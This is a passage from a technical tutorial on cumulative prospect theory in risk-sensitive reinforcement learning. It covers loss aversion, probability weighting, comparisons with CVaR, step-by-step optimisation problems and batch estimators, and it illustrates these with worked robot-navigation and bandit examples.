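CPT scores the whole outcome distribution, including the good episodes. It came from experiments on people. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary gambles. One choice was between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds (about a month's income for a family) and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Of 95 people, 80% took the certain gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same amounts were losses, 92% took the gamble, although it lost 200 more on average than the certain loss.

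Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect. A concave utility of total wealth explains the first answer but not the second. A dislike of variance does not explain the second answer either, since the certain loss had a better average and no variance. The pattern reversed when the probabilities were very small. Most people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of winning 3,000, but preferred a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000.

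In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised prospect theory into cumulative prospect theory (CPT). They meant it to describe how people choose, not how they should choose, so the theory alone gives no reason to build an agent that follows it. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) gave a reason in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which brought CPT into reinforcement learning. They argued that an agent controlling traffic lights should produce the travel times that travellers prefer, and that travellers don't judge uncertain delays by their average.

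### The reference point and the utility curve

CPT first compares each return with a reference point $x_0$. Returns above it are gains and returns below it are losses. A utility curve then gives each return a value:

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} (x - x_0)^a & \text{if } x \ge x_0 \\ -\lambda\,(x_0 - x)^a & \text{if } x < x_0 \end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median exponent $a$ was 0.88 and the median loss-aversion factor $\lambda$ was 2.25, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. In related questions, the students accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win about $202.

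This aversion depended on the reference point, not on the amounts themselves. When the students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, they wanted the win raised by $62 to make up for a $30 larger loss. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

Adding a constant to every return can therefore change the agent's best policy, unless the designer moves the reference point $x_0$ by the same amount. The constant would not change the best policy under expected reward or CVaR.

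The exponent flattens the curve away from the reference point in both directions, so a gain or loss ten times as large counts only about 7.6 times as much. Among gains, this favors a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. Among losses, it favors the gamble, because losing 0.5 for certain counts as worse than an even chance of losing 1.

In the lower tail, the utility curve more than doubles the importance of every loss, but very large losses count for slightly less than in proportion to their size. In the upper tail, better returns always add utility, whereas CVaR gives them no weight. The curve is steepest at the reference point, so an agent gains the most utility per unit of return by improving episodes that end just below it.

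### The weighting function

CPT also replaces probabilities with decision weights, using the function

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\eta}{\left(p^\eta + (1-p)^\eta\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this equals $p$. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of $\eta$ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give two slightly different functions, $w^+$ and $w^-$. Both rise steeply near 0 and near 1 and more slowly in between. They raise probabilities below about 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses, and lower probabilities above those values.

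The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and a 95% chance at only $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance as bad as losing $84. People therefore tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this fourfold pattern.

The students' pay did not depend on their answers, but Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the participants valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. However, they showed little caution about likely gains. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the experiment's use of selling prices, which people tend to set high. The overweighting of small probabilities is thus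 better supported than caution about likely gains.

Even so, the formula is least reliable for the small probabilities that matter most in robot safety. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fits well between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The 2.6% collision rate of Wang and colleagues' best robot is below that range, and so is the 1% crash probability on the detour in the two-route example, which the formula weights at 4%.

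Prashanth and colleagues suggest that overweighting rare events also protects against errors in a model. Their example is a choice between a certain gain of $11 and a 0.1% chance of $10,000. The certain gain is higher on average, but if the true probability is 0.2%, the gamble has the higher average, so an error of 0.1 percentage points reverses the decision. Under CPT with the median parameters, the gamble has the higher value at both probabilities, but the decision reverses at a probability of about 1 in 18,000, so a small error near that point would still change it.

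### Joining the two parts

The 1979 version of the theory applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately. This distorts scores when there are many possible outcomes, as there are for most reinforcement-learning agents. Suppose one robot's return is always 0.80, while another has ten equally likely returns from 0.71 to 0.80. With $x_0 = 0$, each of the ten gets a weight of $w^+(0.1) = 0.186$, for a total of 1.86. The second robot then scores far higher, although its return is never higher than the first robot's.

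The cumulative version avoids this by weighting ranks, an idea that Tversky and Kahneman took from earlier work by the economist John Quiggin and others. For gains, it applies $w^+$ to the probability of doing at least as well as a given return. For losses, it applies $w^-$ to the probability of doing at least as badly. The CPT value of a policy is

$$\text{CPT}(Z) = \int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(u(Z) > z)\big)\, dz - \int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(-u(Z) > z)\big)\, dz$$

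The first integral adds up the gains and the second the losses. When there are only a few possible returns, the formula becomes a weighted sum of their utilities, which Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, write with an explicit reference point. The weights are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{gain } x: &\quad w^+(P(Z \ge x)) - w^+(P(Z > x)) \\ \text{loss } x: &\quad w^-(P(Z \le x)) - w^-(P(Z < x)) \end{aligned}$$

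The weights on the ten returns in the example now sum to 1, and the robot that always returns 0.80 correctly scores higher.

With the median parameters, the weights of the two tails and the middle depend on where the distribution lies:

| Episodes | True share | Weight if all are gains | Weight if all are losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 10% | 28.8% | 17.0% |
| Middle 80% | 80% | 52.5% | 60.5% |
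| Best 10% | 10% | 18.6% | 22.5% |

Probability weighting gives more weight to the best and worst episodes and less to those in between. The largest increase goes to the worst episodes among gains, which makes the agent more cautious, and to the best episodes among losses, which makes it more willing to gamble. If a distribution contains both gains and losses, the weights may not add up to 1, because gains and losses are weighted by separate functions.

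### The two routes under CPT

In the two-route example, a fast crossing returns 0.8, a slow one 0.65 and a crash 0.1. If the designer sets the reference point at 0.5, both safe crossings are gains and a crash is a loss of 0.4.

| Outcome | Utility | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, fast crossing | $0.3^{0.88} = 0.347$ | $w^+(0.9) = 0.712$ | 0.247 |
| Direct, crash | $-2.25 \times 0.4^{0.88} = -1.005$ | $w^-(0.1) = 0.170$ | −0.171 |
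| Detour, slow crossing | $0.15^{0.88} = 0.188$ | $w^+(0.99) = 0.912$ | 0.172 |
| Detour, crash | −1.005 | $w^-(0.01) = 0.040$ | −0.040 |

The direct route scores 0.076 and the detour 0.132, so the robot goes around the crowd.

With the reference point at 0.7, a fast crossing is still a gain, but a slow one is now a loss of 0.05. The direct route scores

$$0.712 \times 0.1^{0.88} - 0.170 \times 2.25 \times 0.6^{0.88} = -0.150$$

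Both outcomes of the detour are losses. The crash is the worse one, so it gets the weight $w^-(0.01) = 0.040$, and the slow crossing gets the remaining 0.960:

$$-0.960 \times 2.25 \times 0.05^{0.88} - 0.040 \times 2.25 \times 0.6^{0.88} = -0.212$$

The robot now drives straight through the crowd, although neither the routes nor their probabilities have changed. It switches at a reference point of about 0.666, just above the return of a slow crossing.

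Adding the parts of CPT one by one shows which of them drives each choice.

| Parts in use | Direct, $x_0$ = 0.5 | Detour, $x_0$ = 0.5 | Direct, $x_0$ = 0.7 | Detour, $x_0$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average return minus $x_0$) | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.030 | −0.056 |
| Loss aversion | 0.180 | 0.140 | −0.045 | −0.125 |
| Probability weighting | 0.145 | 0.121 | −0.031 | −0.072 |
| Loss aversion and weighting | 0.060 | 0.101 | −0.159 | −0.162 |
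| All, including the curved utility | 0.076 | 0.132 | −0.150 | −0.212 |

At $x_0 = 0.5$, loss aversion and probability weighting send the robot around the crowd only when combined. They do so by making a crash on the direct route count almost four times as much as its probability and size would suggest.

At $x_0 = 0.7$, the same two parts leave the routes almost tied, and the curvature of the utility makes the direct route clearly preferable. The curve is steep near the reference point, so the slow crossing's small loss counts 43% more than it would with a linear utility. The crash is much further from that point and counts only 6% more.

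An expected-reward agent also takes the direct route, so that choice alone doesn't show that the CPT agent is risk-seeking. A better test is to raise the crash probability on the direct route, leave the detour unchanged, and see at what probability the CPT agent switches to the detour.

| Objective | Highest crash probability at which the robot takes the direct route |
|---|---|
| CPT, $x_0$ = 0.5 | about 7% |
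| CPT, $x_0$ = 0.7 | about 14% |
| Expected reward | about 22% |
| CPT, $x_0$ = 0.8 | about 24% |

At $x_0 = 0.7$, the CPT agent is still more careful than the expected-reward agent. At $x_0 = 0.8$, a fast crossing only just reaches the reference point and every other outcome is a loss. The agent then accepts a crash probability of 24%, even though the direct route has a lower average return than the detour at that probability (0.632 compared with 0.6445). This gamble resembles the choice most people made when they faced a certain loss of 3,000 pounds.

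Choosing CPT with a large loss-aversion factor is therefore not enough to make a robot careful. If the reference point is so high that ordinary safe crossings count as losses, the robot may take risks to avoid them. The crowd simulator CrowdSim, discussed later, uses a moving reference point.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

Lepel and Barakat tested the reflection effect on trained agents with two bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice between options called arms. In the first, the safe arm always gives a reward of 2, and the risky arm gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. In the second, the same amounts are losses. They trained agents on expected reward, on a risk-averse exponential utility, and on CPT with $a = 0.6$, $\lambda = 2.5$ and $x_0 = 0$. Each agent had the same objective in both problems.

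| Objective | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Risky arm | Safe arm |
| Exponential utility | Safe arm | Safe arm |
| CPT | Safe arm | Risky arm |

Only the CPT agent switched from the safe arm to the risky one when gains became losses. The expected-reward agent switched from the risky arm to the safe one because the risky arm has a better average than the safe arm for gains (2.5 compared with 2) but a worse one for losses.

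The CPT agent's switch follows from its utility curve alone. Among gains, the safe arm is worth $2^{0.6} = 1.52$ and the risky arm half of $5^{0.6}$, or 1.31. Among losses, the agent multiplies both values by −2.5, which reverses their order and gives −3.79 for the safe arm and −3.28 for the risky one. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, since it scales both arms' values equally. Lepel and Barakat describe a weighting function that lowers the probability 1/2, but the coefficients they list appear to leave probabilities unchanged. A lower weight would strengthen the result, because it would make the risky arm less attractive among gains and more attractive among losses.

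The exponent of 0.6 makes the curve bend much more than Tversky and Kahneman's median of 0.88. With all of their median parameters, the agent would choose the safe arm both among gains, where it would score 1.84 against 1.73 for the risky arm, and among losses, where it would score −4.14 against −4.21. The same parameters predict the gamble in the question about losing 3,000 pounds, where the gamble's average loss is only 7% larger than the certain loss. In the bandit it is 25% larger. The experiment shows that a CPT agent can learn the human pattern, but whether it does in a given task depends on the parameters and on how much worse the gamble is on average.

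### Expected return, distortion measures and CVaR as special cases

If the utility is $x - x_0$ and both weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged, the CPT value is the average return minus $x_0$. Subtracting $x_0$ doesn't change which policy is best. If the utility is curved but the probabilities are still unweighted, the CPT value is an expected utility.

Distortion risk measures, which average the returns with weights that depend only on rank, need a straight utility with $x_0 = 0$ and no loss aversion. They also need the two weighting functions to match. In the notation used earlier, $G(u)$ is the total weight of the worst fraction $u$ of episodes. CPT counts losses from the bottom and gains from the top, so it reproduces the measure when

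$$w^-(p) = G(p), \qquad w^+(p) = 1 - G(1-p)$$

With a distortion measure, choosing how to treat rare losses also determines the treatment of rare gains. Lepel and Barakat give the example that no distortion measure can combine extreme pessimism about rare losses with mild optimism about rare gains.

People don't seem to obey this constraint either. If the two functions matched, a person who weighted a 50% chance of a gain below one half would have to weight a 50% chance of a loss above one half. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, all 25 students weighted both chances below one half.

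For CVaR, the worst fraction α of episodes gets all the weight, so the two functions are

$$w^-(p) = \min\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\, 1\right), \qquad w^+(p) = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

At α = 0.25, $w^+(0.9)$ is 0.6, so the direct route scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, which equals its earlier CVaR.

The function $w^-$ rises in a straight line with slope $1/\alpha$ and turns flat at $p = \alpha$, so episodes better than the worst fraction $\alpha$ don't affect CVaR. Lepel and Barakat call CVaR's weighting functions discontinuous, but the formula they give has only a corner, unlike the function for a plain quantile, which jumps. The corner still matters because their policy gradient for CPT assumes that the weighting functions have a derivative everywhere.

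The usual CPT weighting function has no such corner, but it becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1, which makes CPT values harder to estimate from samples.

### Why CPT is not coherent

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) notes that CPT is not a coherent risk measure. In general, it meets only one of the four conditions for coherence, monotonicity, which means that a policy that does at least as well in every case never scores lower.

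Adding a constant to every return doesn't add the same constant to the CPT value. Lowering the reference point from 0.7 to 0.5 has the same effect as adding 0.2 to every return. In the two-route example, this raised the direct route's CPT value by 0.226 and the detour's by 0.344, which made the detour the better route.

Doubling every gain and loss multiplies the score by only $2^{0.88}$, or 1.84, so a sum can score less than the total of its parts' scores. With $x_0 = 0$, two certain gains of 1 score 1 each, or 2 in total, but their sum scores only 1.84.

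More troublingly, CPT can penalize an agent for spreading its risk. With $x_0 = 0$ and the median parameters, a 50% chance of losing 1 scores −1.02. If the agent split this into two independent risks, each with a 50% chance of losing 0.5, the average loss would stay the same and the chance of losing the full amount would fall from 50% to 25%. But the score would drop to −1.07 because the chance of losing something would rise to 75%, so an agent trained on CPT would keep the single large risk.

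Because CPT isn't coherent, it also can't be expressed, as CVaR can, as a worst-case average over a set of altered probabilities. A high CPT value therefore doesn't give the same guarantee that a policy will perform well when bad events become more frequent than they were in training.

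## Why risk over a whole episode cannot be optimised step by step

Policy gradients score whole episodes. Many other reinforcement-learning methods learn a value for each action in each situation and improve these values one step at a time. For expected return, they rely on the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s, a) = E\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \right]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest average return the agent can still get after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The equation holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The agent can ignore the reward it has already collected, because that reward adds the same amount to every option. If the agent starts from arbitrary values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

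Neither CVaR nor CPT has this additive structure, so the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected.

### When the first reward changes the second action

In an invented two-step task, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives 0.5, and a gamble, which gives 0 or 1.2 with equal probability. There is no discounting, and α = 0.5.

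| Action after 0 | Action after 1 | Average return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| Safe | Gamble | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 1.05 | 0.6 |

The best policy for CVaR gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 1. Under this policy, the episodes that start with a 0 make up the whole worst half, so CVaR is their average, which is higher with the gamble. After a 1, the safe action brings the total to 1.5 and keeps the episode out of the worst half, while a lost gamble would put it there.

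If the agent recalculated halfway through the episode, after a reward of 0, it would also abandon the best plan. With the same α, the remaining reward has a CVaR of 0.5 under the safe action and 0 under the gamble, so the agent would switch to the safe action. Researchers call this time inconsistency.

Under CPT, the reward an agent has already collected can change its next choice, because it moves the agent relative to its reference point. Lepel and Barakat's CPT agent chose a certain reward of 2 over an even chance of 5 or 0. If it had already lost 5, the certain reward would leave it with a loss of 3, worth −4.83, while the gamble would be worth −3.28, so it would gamble. Probability weighting further complicates step-by-step optimisation, because the weight given to an episode depends on how its return ranks among all possible episodes, including those that diverged at the first step.

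### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk, also called dynamic risk, applies it again at every step. For CVaR, the nested version replaces the average in the Bellman equation:

$$D^*(s,a) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} D^*(s', a') \right]$$

Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) developed equations of this kind. They make step-by-step optimisation possible again, and the best policy depends only on the current state. However, the quantity being optimised is no longer the average return of the worst episodes.

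Suppose a safe crossing returns 1 and a crash returns 0, and the robot can take one of two routes. On the open route, a pedestrian steps out with probability 30%, and the robot then fails to dodge with probability 30%. On the narrow route, the robot passes through two gaps and has a 10% chance of crashing in each. With α = 0.2, the scores are:

| Route | Crash probability | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
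|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Narrow | 19% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The open route, which follows an example in Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), shows how nesting CVaR compounds caution. Once a pedestrian has stepped out, the 30% chance of a crash covers the entire worst fifth of outcomes, so nested CVaR values the situation at 0. At the start, the 30% chance of reaching that situation again covers the worst fifth, so the whole route is also valued at 0. Static CVaR can multiply the probability of an episode by at most 5, whereas nested CVaR can multiply it by up to 5 at each step, or 25 over two steps.

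Nesting has the opposite effect on the narrow route. Nested CVaR raises the crash probability at the first gap to 50%, which also lowers the robot's chance of reaching the second, so the overall crash probability rises only to 75%, compared with 95% under static CVaR. A nested-CVaR robot would therefore choose the narrow route, even though it would crash there more than twice as often.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists compounding as a drawback of nested risk. Lim and Malik note that nested CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too conservative. Nested CVaR is a poor substitute for static CVaR when the designer cares about the worst crossings as a whole.

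### Adding a running threshold to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to optimise static CVaR step by step. They start from the maximisation formula for CVaR and swap the order of the two searches, so that the agent first fixes a target return $k$ and then looks for the best policy:

$$\max_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_k \left\{ k - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E\left[(k - Z)^+\right] \right\}$$

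For a fixed $k$, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary average, the expected shortfall below the target. The agent only needs to know how much of the target remains. It adds this threshold to its state and updates it after every reward:

$$k_{t+1} = \frac{k_t - r_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining target in the units of the next step. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs nothing from its history beyond the current state and the threshold.

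In the two-step task, a target of 1.2 leaves a threshold of 1.2 after a first reward of 0. The safe action then misses the threshold by 0.7 and the gamble by 0.6 on average, so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 1, only 0.2 remains, which the safe action always reaches. The search over $k$ compares the scores of different targets:

| Target $k$ | Best action after 0 | Best action after 1 | Score |
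|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe | Either | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | Gamble | Safe | 0.6 |
| 2 | Gamble | Either | 0.1 |

Lim and Malik describe a shortcut that alternates between finding the best policy for the current target and moving the target to that policy's α-quantile. This can get stuck on a worse policy. If the target starts at 0.5, the agent plays safe after receiving 0, so the quantile is 0.5 again and the target doesn't move.

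A deterministic policy is enough once the agent tracks the threshold. Ni and Lai (2026) explain in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that, for a fixed starting target, the expected shortfall is linear in the probability of each action. A random mixture of actions therefore can't do better than the best action in it.

Tracking the threshold also keeps later calculations consistent with the plan. After a 0, the agent still has to reach its target of 1.2, so gambling remains its best choice. Bäuerle and Ott therefore suggest that a decision-maker could fix the target instead of α as a measure of risk aversion.

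### Redistributing the reward

The threshold makes the problem solvable in principle, but it makes learning harder. The agent gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it is penalised for any shortfall. If episodes never end, that penalty never arrives, and a value of zero for every situation and threshold satisfies Bäuerle and Ott's recursion. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that this useless solution is the only bounded one. Bäuerle and Ott avoid it by restricting the search to a special class of unbounded value functions, but that restriction is difficult to enforce in a neural network.

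Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at every step for reducing the remaining shortfall. In the notation used here, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = k_t^+ - (k_t - r_t)^+$$

where $k^+$ is $k$ if $k$ is positive and zero otherwise. With a target of 1.2, a first reward of 1 earns the agent 1, and a safe second action earns only 0.2, the part still missing. Across an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted rewards add up to

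$$k_0^+ - (k_0 - Z)^+$$

The starting target fixes the first term, so maximising this total is the same as minimising the expected shortfall. For a positive target, it is also the same as maximising the capped return $\min(Z, k_0)$ that Mead and colleagues use.

The Bellman equation for the redistributed reward has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting values. Only a limited range of thresholds matters, because outside it every policy either always reaches the target or always misses it. Muni and colleagues divide this range into a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. One training run covers all starting thresholds and therefore all levels of α. Their tests support the method, but they prove convergence for grids, not for large neural networks.

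### Why tracking the risk level fails

A threshold can take any value, while a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it look easier to track. Chow and colleagues therefore proposed adding the current risk level to the state. For a fixed policy, this uses a correct decomposition:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\, \text{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / p_s}(Z \mid s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the true probability of reaching situation $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is the probability that an imagined adversary puts in its place, which can be at most $p_s/\alpha$. The risk level in each situation changes accordingly. In the two-step task, the best policy has a risk level of 1 after a 0, where every episode belongs to the worst half, and a risk level of 0 after a 1.

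Chow and colleagues then let the agent pick the best action for each situation and risk level separately. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can give the wrong answer, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. In the paper's example, the agent starts in one of two situations with equal probability. One always gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and wins 100 with probability 60%.

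At α = 0.5, the certain option has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has a CVaR of −14, so the true optimum is 0, but the decomposition gives 4. To bring the certain option's score down to 0, the adversary must put all the weight on the situation with the choice, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at level 1, the agent would switch to the gamble, which averages 40. The adversary's best weight is therefore 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the other situation contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. The decomposition lets the agent choose its action in response to the adversary's weights, whereas a real agent has to commit to one action, which is then scored with the worst weights for it.

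Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to this mismatch. When a policy's actions depend on the risk level, its calculated value can be higher than its true CVaR but never lower. They also construct a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, and recommend training separate policies for different risk levels. Running thresholds don't have this problem, because each α can start from its own threshold.

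Quantiles are an exception. Hau and colleagues prove that a risk-level decomposition works for them, because it takes a maximum rather than a minimum over the ways of dividing the risk. The agent also maximises when it chooses an action, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. Luo and Delage's quantile gradient builds on this property.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future return for each action, often as a set of quantiles. Each sampled return moves the estimate of the τ-quantile up by an amount proportional to τ if the return is above the estimate, or down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ if it is below. These movements balance when a fraction τ of returns lies below the estimate.

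When the distribution of returns is available, a natural way to make an agent cautious is to choose the action whose future return has the highest CVaR. Dabney and colleagues introduced this kind of risk-weighted choice. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) applied distributional learning to navigation, including the crowd tasks discussed later.

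Lim and Malik prove that this greedy choice can miss both the static and the nested optimum. Suppose that when a pedestrian steps out on the open route, the robot can brake for a guaranteed return of 0.05. Dodging at that point has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.2, so the robot brakes. Its static CVaR for the whole crossing is then 0.05, although always dodging would give 0.55. The best static policy here doesn't need the reward collected so far as an input.

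The method doesn't optimise nested CVaR either. Suppose the robot can't brake but can refuse to set out, again for a return of 0.05. A nested-CVaR robot refuses, because it values crossing at 0. The distributional robot crosses, because it evaluates the full distribution of returns from the start and gets 0.55. Its learned distributions are correct in both examples, but at each step it applies the risk measure only to the future return, ignoring what came before.

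To fix this, Lim and Malik track a threshold and choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it under the learned distribution. In 2022, they tested this method on a task with three successive choices between two random rewards, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the other with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For α above about 0.63, the best fixed strategy over the whole task was to choose the higher-mean reward every time. When the greedy method reached the last choice, it ignored the earlier ones and preferred the lower-variance reward until α reached about 0.83. It was too cautious between these two values, because independent risks partly cancel over several steps.

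Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options and tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The threshold method had a higher CVaR than the greedy one, especially at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the greedy agent had a lower average and a lower CVaR at α = 0.25 than a risk-neutral agent. This comparison used only three training runs, and they caution that longer training could change the results.

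Their method stores one distribution per situation and action, although the best future behaviour may depend on the threshold. Their theory therefore covers only tasks where some optimal policy ignores past rewards, and they don't prove that learning converges even for those tasks. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises this gap and proposes a method with a convergence proof for general risk measures. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses distributional learning to find history-dependent policies for spectral risk measures, which include CVaR and give worse-ranked outcomes at least as much weight as better-ranked ones.

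### Why CPT can require randomness and history

A deterministic policy with a running threshold is enough to optimise static CVaR. Lepel and Barakat show that CPT has no such guarantee. In their example, action A always gives 1, while action B gives 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. Utility is linear. The weighting function multiplies probabilities by five up to 10%, then rises linearly from 0.5 at 10% to 1 at 100%.

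| Policy | CPT value |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 |
| Always B | 1.08 |
| B with probability 20%, otherwise A | 1.19 |

The mixture gives a 10% chance of 1.5, which the weighting function treats as 50%. It also gives a 10% chance of 0, and the remaining 90% chance of at least 1 gets a weight of 0.944. The score is therefore 0.944 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.19. Choosing B more often would raise the chance of 1.5, but each further percentage point would add much less weight.

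Mixing actions can't help in this way under CVaR, which is highest when the agent always picks the same action, as in the two-route example. The example here proves that a CPT agent sometimes needs randomness, but not that a typical one does. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, always choosing A would score 1 in the same task, while the 20% mixture would score only 0.79.

Lepel and Barakat use the same weighting function to show that history can matter too. In their example, the first step gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its utility is $1 - e^{-x/2}$. Without probability weighting, the agent could ignore any reward it had already collected, because that reward would multiply the utility differences between later options by the same factor.

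With probability weighting, the best policy that ignores the first reward gambles 40% of the time and scores 0.616. A policy that gambles 40% of the time after a first reward of 1, and never after a 0, scores 0.625. Both policies have a 10% chance of reaching the highest total, 3, and the weighting function inflates that chance to 50%. Gambling after a 0 adds risk but can't lead to a total of 3, so it doesn't benefit from this inflation.

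### Applying CPT at every step

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) changes the objective so that it again satisfies a recursive equation. It replaces the average at each step of the Bellman equation with a CPT value, much as nested risk replaces it with CVaR. The paper proves that repeated updates converge under certain conditions on the utility and weighting functions.

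At each step, the resulting agent applies CPT to the sum of that step's reward and the value of what follows, which has already passed through CPT at every later step. An agent that maximises the CPT value of the return applies CPT only once, to the total. The two values can differ even without uncertainty. Suppose a three-step episode always gives rewards of 0, 0 and 4, with a reference point of 0, the median exponent of 0.88 and no discounting. The CPT value of the return is $4^{0.88} = 3.39$. Applying CPT at every step raises the final reward to the power 0.88 three times, which gives 2.57.

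Splitting the same episode into more steps would lower the value further, even though the return would stay the same. Per-step CPT may suit a person who experiences each step as a separate gain or loss. The CPT value of the return better fits travellers who judge a journey by its total delay.

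## Algorithms that train an agent on its CPT value

The CPT value of a whole episode does not satisfy a Bellman equation, so the algorithms that maximise it use batches of complete episodes. They estimate the current policy's CPT value, or the gradient of that value, and then adjust the policy to increase the value.

### Estimating the CPT value from a batch

The estimator of Prashanth and colleagues runs the policy for $m$ episodes and sorts the returns from worst, $Z_{(1)}$, to best, $Z_{(m)}$. It then scores the batch as if each of these returns had probability $1/m$. Jie, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, give the final form, in which each return's utility is multiplied by a difference of the weighting function:

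$$\begin{aligned} \text{weight of a gain at rank } i: &\quad w^+\!\left(\tfrac{m-i+1}{m}\right) - w^+\!\left(\tfrac{m-i}{m}\right) \\ \text{weight of a loss at rank } i: &\quad w^-\!\left(\tfrac{i}{m}\right) - w^-\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{m}\right) \end{aligned}$$

Suppose four crossings return 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reference point is 0.5. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the calculation is:

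| Return | Utility | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.005 | $w^-(1/4) = 0.294$ | −0.295 |
| 0.6 | 0.132 | $w^+(3/4) - w^+(2/4) = 0.148$ | 0.019 |
| 0.7 | 0.243 | $w^+(2/4) - w^+(1/4) = 0.130$ | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.347 | $w^+(1/4) = 0.291$ | 0.101 |

The estimated CPT value is −0.143, although the average return, 0.55, is above the reference point. If the weighting functions left probabilities unchanged, every weight would be 1/4.

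The average return of a small batch is a noisy but unbiased estimate of expected return, whereas the CPT estimate is biased because the weighting function is curved. On the direct route of the two-route example, 66% of four-episode batches contain no crash and score 0.347. Averaged over all possible batches, the estimate is 0.182, while the true CPT value is 0.076. For the detour, the average estimate is 0.173 and the true value is 0.132. With batches of four, the direct route therefore looks slightly better than the detour on average, and averaging over more batches of the same size would not remove this error. With ten episodes per batch, the average estimates are 0.130 for the direct route and 0.166 for the detour, which is the correct order.

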